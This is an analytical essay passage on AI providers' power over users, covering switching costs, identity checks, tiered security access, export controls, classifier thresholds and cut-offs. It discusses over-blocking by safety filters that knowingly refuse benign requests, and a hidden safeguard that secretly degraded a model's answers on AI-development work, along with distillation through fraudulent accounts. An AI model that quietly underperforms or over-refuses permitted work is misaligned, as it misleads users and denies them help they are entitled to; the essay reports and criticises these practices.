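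*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists what makes switching AI providers hard. Users lose their conversation history and the personalisation built on it. Companies have to reconnect the AI to their other software, set up permissions again, and redo tests they wrote for one model's behaviour. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds that a competing provider may lack the spare computing capacity to serve a new customer at a reasonable price.

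The evidence is mixed on how much these costs keep customers from switching. In mid-2025, when closed models still dominated OpenRouter, they cost $1.86 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well, according to a study that Taboga cites. Buyers were evidently paying for something besides performance, such as reliability or not having to switch.

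Closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Taboga takes this as a sign that users' attachment is not permanent. That may be right, but the four developers' traffic nearly tripled over the same six months, so their share could have fallen largely because new work went elsewhere. The start-up Lindy is a clearer example of a customer leaving. It reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

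OpenRouter also attracts the customers who find it easiest to leave. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from its data, and that those with tested connections to their own systems probably move more slowly. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms that used several models still sent more than 90% of their work to one of them, so having used a second model is not much protection.

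An alternative can restrain a provider even if hardly anyone switches to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what closed providers can charge because customers could credibly leave. It also warns that switching may become harder as AI gets cheaper, because providers increasingly compete through tools and stored work that customers cannot easily take with them.

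Lindy could choose when to move, but a firm whose provider suspends it has to move at once. Its losses may be far larger in the first week than a year later. Clayton and colleagues leave out these early losses because they study the medium run, when firms have had time to rearrange their purchases but nobody has had time to build a new financial system. Their measure therefore probably understates how much power a sudden suspension gives a provider over a user who cannot wait.

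### Complying before anyone asks

In the theory, the gatekeeper never cuts anyone off. It knows the most each firm will accept and asks for no more, so every firm complies. A gatekeeper whose threats always work would therefore have a long record without suspensions, as would one that never makes threats.

People may comply even without a threat if they can guess what the gatekeeper would dislike. Suppose the company that hesitates to testify against its AI provider sees a 2% chance of losing access if it testifies, and values that access at 40. Its expected loss is 0.8, so it has a reason to stay silent unless testifying is worth at least that much to it. Testimony mostly benefits other people, so its value to the company may well be lower. Many companies could stay silent because of a risk this small, even if the provider has done nothing.

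Compliance under threat is difficult to observe. Columbia Business School's *Identifying the Response to Pressure* notes that many threats are never carried out once the target complies, and so leave little evidence. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) used language models to search large collections of text for signs of pressure on firms. They found that firms respond differently to threats of future measures than to measures already in force.

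Finance offers some evidence that private companies do part of the enforcement themselves. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the political scientist Daniel Drezner on targeted financial sanctions, which work less through governments' compliance than through banks' own calculations of risk. The United States and its allies have threatened to cut European banks off from American funding over their dealings with Iran. A bank under that threat has good reason to turn away even lawful customers if it can't be sure which of them might get it cut off. A company that builds its product on someone else's AI model could, for similar reasons, forbid its users from doing things the provider allows.

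But firms that expect pressure can also prepare to resist it. The later version of *Geoeconomic Pressure* finds that export controls lead targeted firms to do more research and development, while sanctions lead firms to change their supply chains, according to Pflueger's (2026) commentary, *Discussion*. An AI user who fears losing access might likewise set up a second supplier instead of keeping quiet. Which response is more common probably depends on whether the user can afford a second supplier.

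All this evidence comes from trade and finance, and none of it measures how AI users behave. Even for trade, Clayton and colleagues say the field still needs credible evidence of the effects of threats. To study AI users, a researcher would have to find out what they would have said or done if they had not feared losing access, and a company that has censored itself to please its provider has little reason to admit it.

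## Checking who users are and where they are

To exclude one person, a provider must be able to recognise them. If it knows its customers only by their email addresses, someone banned for writing malicious software can open another account the same day. The provider must then tolerate that person or withdraw the model from everyone. Payment cards, phone numbers and internet addresses help identify users, but people can borrow or change them more easily than a passport.

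Identification also increases how much a gatekeeper can demand. A firm that would give up as much as 40 to keep its access will give up no more than 5 if it can return under another name for 5. If an identity check prevents the firm from returning this way, the gatekeeper can again demand up to 40.

A provider can enforce a ban on malicious software by reading requests, without knowing who sent them. To punish the baker for her political post, it has to connect her bookkeeping account with the name she posts under. An identity check that keeps the malware writer out also makes that connection easier, which makes it easier to threaten the baker.

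### How a provider verifies an account

Anthropic asks some users of its Claude models for a physical identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the request may appear when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", during a routine integrity check, or as part of another safety or compliance measure. It doesn't name the capabilities, so users can't tell in advance which ones could prompt a request.

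To complete Anthropic's identity check, a user needs an original, undamaged and in-date passport, driving licence or national identity card. They also need a phone with a camera, because the check may include a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, student cards, temporary paper documents or digital IDs, including driving licences stored on a phone. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

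An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses them and how long it keeps them, and can view them through Persona's system, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train models on them, and that it shares them with nobody else unless a valid legal process requires it.

A user who fails the identity check can try again several times and then write to Anthropic through a help form. Anthropic may still ban a user who passes. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists being under age and having opened the account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban, and the check may reveal either one. A banned user can appeal to Anthropic's own Safeguards team.

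In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for identification before letting them use some of its most advanced models through the API. At first, one person's ID could verify one organisation every 90 days (Singh, 2025). The current rule in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* is stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after further attempts. OpenAI may also compare a company's details with official business or tax records and screen it for legal and other risks.

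The two companies differ most in what happens after a refusal. Anthropic invites users to contact it if they have run out of attempts. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give further details of a decision, although some users may be able to retry or appeal. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical card and then being unable to start again. But an organisation that fails verification keeps the access it already had, so OpenAI withholds only the products that require verification.

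### Public, verified and approved access

Identification also lets a provider give different people different versions of its service. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity, where the same skill can help someone repair a system or break into it. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026 and now goes by the name Daybreak, gives approved users models that refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI divides access as follows:

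| Tier | Who can have it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
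| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

An independent researcher who passes every check can therefore normally get no further than Blue. Neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A hospital's security team would presumably do well on the last criterion, but a hobbyist who finds flaws in old routers can't tell how much it counts.

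OpenAI argues that the tiers let it be more generous with access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks but that wide access for defenders is crucial. If OpenAI couldn't tell defenders from attackers, it would have to refuse both or help both. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI also thinks it inappropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the Red tier, for which OpenAI itself decides which organisations get access, one at a time.

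Approved accounts are worth stealing, so OpenAI also requires individual members to have a hardware security key, a small device that they plug into a computer or tap against a phone. Logging in requires a secret credential stored on the key, which the owner can't copy to another device, so a thief with only the password can't get in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes the identity check, which connects a real person to the account when that person applies, from the key, which protects the account at later logins. The key also makes an approved account harder to share, because users would have to pass the device around.

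OpenAI announced the stronger login rules for 1 June 2026, later moved the start to 1 September, and gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply. Organisations can instead attest that their own login systems resist phishing. Members without a suitable key return to standard access and keep their ChatGPT accounts. If they later fix the problem, they must verify their identity and apply again, and they may not be accepted.

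### Rules about countries and owners

Some rules exclude customers because of where they are or who owns them, whatever they use the model for. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are subject to control from countries where it doesn't sell. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

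Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean firm, which owns 60% of an Irish one. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the Irish firm, which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the Singaporean firm, which controls the Irish one. Anthropic doesn't say how it counts indirect ownership, though its wider wording about control could cover the Irish firm either way.

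Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. If so, a customer's good behaviour is little reassurance, because the government could order it to act differently. But the rule also means an excluded firm can do almost nothing to qualify. The Irish firm can regain access only by changing its owner, however it uses Claude.

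A rule based on nationality requires different evidence from one based on location or ownership. An internet address suggests where someone is, and a company register may show who owns a firm, but even a driving licence usually doesn't state its holder's citizenship. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models for all customers in response to a US order that applied only to foreign nationals, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* recounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would let a company comply with a similar order while cutting off fewer customers, but they would also make such orders easier to issue.

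### Fake accounts and copied models

Providers also want to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

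The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic says that individual requests could also look harmless, and that the copying became visible when many accounts sent variations of the same request. Resellers ran the accounts in large networks, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Requiring a different person's passport for each account would make such a network much more expensive to run.

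Anthropic responded partly by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. The fake accounts were real, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals as well as the security interest it emphasises. Its investigation also shows that a provider can learn a lot about users without identity documents. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and timing, and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers.

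### Cloud customers

The fraudulent accounts reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms as well as through Anthropic's own API. A customer can also avoid the model provider by renting chips and running its own model, and then only the cloud company can ask who the customer is.

US export controls mostly cover the movement of chips, software and technology, and they generally let a data centre in Malaysia rent computing power to a company in China that couldn't legally import the same chips. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes exceptions. Remote access to controlled technology can count as an export, and Americans who support certain activities may need a licence from the Commerce Department or from the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. A cloud company can't tell whether it needs a licence unless it knows who its customer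 is and, in some cases, what the customer is doing.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it now controls exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate version was still waiting for a vote on 30 July. Freshfields thought Congress might add the measure to the annual defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists three export-control laws in the version of that bill negotiated in December, and the act isn't among them.

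The Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict, and wouldn't by itself ban any customer. The burden on cloud companies could therefore be small or very large. Freshfields advises them to start reviewing how they vet customers. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a milder proposal from June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

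### Where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to show the location of advanced AI chips they send abroad. Its supporters in Congress want to make it harder to smuggle advanced chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The negotiated defence bill released on 8 December includes the Act, but Techkoll reports that Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 9 December, so the Act was not yet law.

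Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including inspections at the buyer's site and automatic "ping" checks of location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds a third method, in which companies attest to where their chips are.

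In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back, a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds comes from at most 150*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delay could explain it. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place.

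The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, because a buyer who knows when the inspector is coming can move things beforehand.

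Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that without location checks, the government must either restrict exports broadly or approve more of them and accept more smuggling. With the checks, they say, it could approve more sales to honest buyers. But a location check shows only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia passes the check even if a Chinese company rents it, a gap the Remote Access Security Act addresses.

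### What the checks cost users

Identity checks unintentionally exclude some people. Anyone whose only identification is a temporary paper card or a phone app can't pass Anthropic's check, and OpenAI also rejects temporary driving licences and digital cards. Hardware keys cost money and can be hard for people with limited dexterity or vision to use. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that the keys may be unavailable in some countries, whose researchers would then lose access.

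Others lose access without learning why. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, several members of the company's cyber programme reported in August 2026 that their approval had disappeared. Support staff told one user, who had been in the programme for more than a month, that a technical fault was to blame and to apply again. The user reapplied and was found ineligible. Staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new decision.

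OpenAI has since apologised for an error in its verification process and said it removed access from the affected accounts. Either the first approvals or the later rejections may have been mistaken, but the users had no way to find out which, because OpenAI doesn't explain its decisions.

Verified users are also no longer anonymous to the provider. When OpenAI introduced its checks for organisations, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* said one likely purpose was to connect real identities to requests that get past a model's safeguards, such as a request for help with a terrorist attack. The same checks would also link users to their questions about an illness or a plan to report an employer. Users who fear this may not ask such questions, even if the provider never checks who asked them.

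A record made for one purpose can be used for another. In February 2026, researchers found some of Persona's software code on the open internet. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reports that it included 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for bad press about a person. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that clients choose from these options and that a client checking ages wouldn't need them all. Persona also said the site held no customer data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*. The code is evidence of what the software can do, but it doesn't show that Persona ran those checks on anyone who wanted to use a chatbot.

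Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its safety and legal obligations. A later owner could change that policy, and a court could already order the company to hand over records. Deleting the images early protects users better than a promise about their use, because nobody can steal or reuse deleted images. In 2025, hackers got the stored government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the messaging platform Discord through an outside contractor. The next year, Discord told users that its vendors deleted most documents immediately after confirming their age, while an earlier version of its help page had told some British users that Persona might keep theirs for up to seven days.

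## Filtering requests and answers automatically

A provider can use an identity check to decide who may use a service, but it can also decide separately about every request. People can't read millions of requests a day, so providers use classifiers, smaller automated systems that label a request or an answer, for example as allowed or blocked.

Anthropic has described in some detail how it filters Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as Claude Mythos 5 but more filters around it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners.

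### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to find out why her company's payment page keeps crashing. The provider first checks her account, which determines whether she may use the model and how strict the filters will be. Anthropic applies looser filters to security and life-science professionals it has vetted. The age of an account can matter too. When Anthropic announced the next version in September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it stopped offering new API accounts a feature that people had used to copy its models. Existing accounts kept the feature for the time being.

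A classifier then examines the request. For cybersecurity, Anthropic does this in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Anthropic's system then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This presumably saves money, because the second model reads only a small part of the traffic.

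Anthropic also trains the main model to decline dangerous requests, so the model may refuse even when the classifier finds nothing wrong. Classifiers check the answer as well, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous reply.

If a classifier flags the programmer's request, the result depends on how she reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the company sends the request to its latest Opus model, which is less capable, and notifies her. This is called a fallback. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a category of reason, unless the developer has opted into a fallback. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse and can flag her account even if no single request looked alarming.

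The people who can change these steps are mostly the provider's staff:

| Step | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | The provider, sometimes under government orders | At once |
| Score at which a classifier blocks | The provider | At once |
| What a classifier has learned to block | The provider | About two weeks to several weeks in two recent cases |
| Standing instructions to the model | The provider, and developers in their own products | At once |
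| The model's training to refuse | The provider | Often only with the next model |
| What happens after a block | The provider, and API developers within its limits | Days |

A provider can technically change a filter at once, but a careful one would test the change first. In June 2026, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new cybersecurity classifier. It worked with the US government, which had just restricted one of Anthropic's models after researchers reported a way around the existing filters. Changing the model itself takes longer. When tests found that Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, Anthropic mostly fixed the problem by changing the standing instructions in its app, and left retraining for future models.

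The programmer can't change any of these steps. She can only reword her request, complain or go elsewhere.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, which can be read as the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks requests that score above it. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

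The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful one, and *F* the damage from blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If answering a harmful request would be 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. This means knowingly blocking requests that are almost certainly harmless. If the provider can give a slightly worse answer instead of blocking the request, the threshold should be even lower, because a programmer loses less from a slightly worse answer than from no answer.

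*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". Fable 5's filters blocked these as well as ambiguous requests, such as searching for software vulnerabilities (which may serve defence or attack), and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. The margin also provides some protection when a filter fails, because someone who gets only slightly past the filter will probably reach something harmless.

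Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and at first it blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while the company refined the filter. That is a reasonable defence, but the earlier release benefited people in other fields, such as lawyers, while biologists got a model without the part they needed.

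Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. People could now ask about symptoms or lab results with far less interruption, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

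Counts of blocked requests can be misleading, because they fall both when a classifier becomes more accurate and when the provider permits more. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters than from the previous ones. Part of the reduction came from a decision to let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to exploit them. The same announcement describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, meaning harmless requests that a filter flags. That is a different quantity, since some interventions are correct.

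Reported false positive rates also depend on how a provider defines a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because it counts a blocked request as a false positive only if it is one "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the margin. Anthropic's August post on biology had counted those requests as false positives. Under the narrower definition, a provider could keep widening the margin and block more harmless requests without reporting more false positives.

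### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if harmful requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 10 million requests and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
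| Harmful | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 199,800 | 9,790,200 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 209,700 | 9,790,300 | 10,000,000 |

About 95% of the flagged requests are harmless. The classifier flags only 2% of harmless requests, but there are 999 of them for every harmful one. Catching the remaining 100 harmful requests would hardly change the proportion. For even half the flags to be correct, the provider would have to cut that 2% to about 0.1%.

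A mild response to a single flag is therefore much easier to justify than a severe one. Sending all 209,700 requests to a weaker model would briefly inconvenience many people. Suspending an account for each flag would punish users for about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, though they can also mislead. Suppose 0.1% of accounts belong to attackers who send only harmful requests, everyone else sends only harmless ones, and the classifier's mistakes are independent. An account whose first two requests both trigger a flag then has about a 71% chance of belonging to an attacker. But real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone who repairs security systems for a living may trigger the same filter every day for the same innocent reason.

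Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn acknowledged that the filters might block some benign requests at first. The 95% figure doesn't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless, and an average across all users is weak evidence of how often fallbacks affect people who work near a forbidden subject.

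Programmers seem to have triggered the filters much more often. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming through a command line, the filters sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the underlying model, scored 88% on the test, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so Fable 5 lost about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. The June classifier then flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so someone like the programmer with the crashing payment page was more likely to be blocked.

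### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. It also promised to tell users whenever a request went to Opus 4.8. Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a further safeguard that users would not be able to see.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The safeguard targeted "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining systems (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training across many chips, and AI chip design.

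When the system detected such work, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The passage named three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding instructions the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of parameters, often extra ones that the provider can switch on when it wants them.

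Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected the safeguard to make the model worse at developing frontier models but to have little other effect on its behaviour. The system card also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase that distress.

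The company said it might otherwise speed up developers who build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. But such terms mostly restrain people who intend to honour them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* inferred that the company was thinking especially of rivals in China.

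Researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic could openly restrict cybersecurity and biology requests. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he objected to a model that becomes less intelligent "without notifying me". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used an ordinary classifier for AI research too.

Others doubted that the safeguard served its stated purpose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Howard argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic could reply that slowing less careful developers reduces risk even if Anthropic doesn't slow down. That reply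 depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which Anthropic judged for itself.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. The published target was narrower than that, but its limits were unclear. Much AI safety research also involves training language models, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that safety researchers couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and became very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The 0.03% estimate leaves out such people, who may have avoided the model without ever receiving a weakened answer.

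Anthropic gave way on 10 June, the day after the launch. It kept the restriction but made it visible. Requests that triggered it would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as already happened for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June.

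*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust and takes time to build. It said an invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. It warned that the visible replacement might block more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Lambert also gave the company credit for acting quickly, but thought it had not fully repaired the trust it had broken.

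### Restrictions that users can see and restrictions they can't

When the provider visibly blocks a request, the programmer knows to try another model. If it secretly weakens the answer instead, she may spend a week following bad advice without realising that she needs an alternative. She also can't comply with a rule if she doesn't know she has broken it.

Visible blocks also help the provider find its mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that users' complaints about wrongly blocked requests have made Anthropic's classifiers more accurate over the years. Users can't report a false positive they haven't noticed. A hidden filter could also gradually cover more subjects while outsiders blame the worse answers on an ordinary decline in quality. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a commenter on the post described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the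 mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice.

The best argument for secrecy is that each visible block gives an attacker information about the filter. But Anthropic used visible blocks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a failure could do more immediate damage, and the post asks why secrecy was not needed there too. One commenter expected a determined state to learn to recognise the weakened answers, so secrecy would mainly have deceived ordinary users. Another doubted that a state could recognise them, because someone who had never seen the model's full ability at AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with.

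Anthropic disclosed that it had the policy, but not when it was applying it. Another provider might disclose neither. That provider could give the baker worse bookkeeping after her political post, and she would have no account closure to complain about.

### Protecting the public or the provider

Cybersecurity and biology filters protect third parties, such as a hospital whose computers an attacker might disable. A filter on AI development withholds help from the provider's competitors. It is still a rule about how customers may use the model, but the company that enforces it profits from it.

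Anthropic may well have been sincere about the danger of speeding up careless developers. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the hidden safeguard had strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. When a rule serves both safety and monopoly, its design is better evidence of the company's motives than the company's statements are.

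By that standard, the AI-development safeguard seems to protect Anthropic more than the other safeguards do. Security and biology professionals can apply for looser filters if Anthropic vets them. The system card describes no similar route for an AI developer with excellent safeguards, even though the stated worry was about developers without them. Anthropic also stayed free to do the work itself. A company might have good reason to trust itself more than its rivals, but this would be easier to believe if an outside body could grant exemptions.

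The restriction could also increase dependence on the gatekeeper. If the best models speed up AI research and their owners keep that help for themselves, competitors will find it harder to catch up and users will have fewer alternatives. The size of this effect is unclear. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was well below the level of the company's human engineers at AI research, and a competitor could still use Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

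### Guarantees about how a model is run

Developers often publish a model spec, which describes how they want a model to behave and guides its training. Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the constitution tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The hidden safeguard pushed Claude to fall short without making that clear, though the constitution's text stayed the same. A spec that guides training is therefore a weak guarantee if the company can alter the model's behaviour during inference, when the model is answering requests.

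Forethought, a research organisation, thinks hidden changes at this stage are especially easy to misuse. A company can introduce and withdraw them quickly, and can aim them at one political party or even one person. Once a company has the tools, a government might press it to use them for the government's own purposes.

Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Companies would have to disclose any such interventions prominently, and employees who discovered a violation could reasonably blow the whistle. It also proposes that companies publish "system specs" covering the whole service, including its filters and hidden instructions, or declare that their existing specs apply to the service as well as the model. Third parties would eventually check that companies were keeping these commitments.

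Forethought admits that pledges alone offer rather weak protection, and they are also hard to word. Anthropic had disclosed its safeguard, so a pledge against undisclosed interventions might not have prevented it. The requirement for prominent disclosure would have forced Anthropic to announce the policy properly, but the company might still have been free to weaken individual answers in secret. A stricter pledge could require a notice with every altered answer, but it would have to distinguish sabotage from routine instructions that also alter answers under certain conditions, such as to keep answers short or to be careful with medical questions.

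Outside auditors would struggle to catch a violation. If an intervention affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor would need to send about 10,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. The auditor would then have to distinguish the deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake by the model. Testing a suspected topic directly would be quicker, but it would miss an intervention aimed at particular customers unless the auditor could use their accounts.

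An auditor inside the company could inspect the settings and records instead of guessing from the answers. The auditor would need continuing access, including to records of who changed the filters and when, because the company could switch the intervention on again the day after a single inspection.

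## Cutting off models and cloud services

Suspending a service can cut a customer off from email, stored files and every application built on it at once, whereas blocking a request withholds only one answer. The customer may also need those files to move to another provider. In 2025, Microsoft disabled services, or had some part in disabling them, for an international prosecutor because of American sanctions, an oil refiner because of European sanctions, and a military intelligence unit because of Microsoft's own terms of service.

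### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. A few months earlier, the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan, as Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported, and he lost access to his Microsoft email account. According to JusticeInfo, he had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

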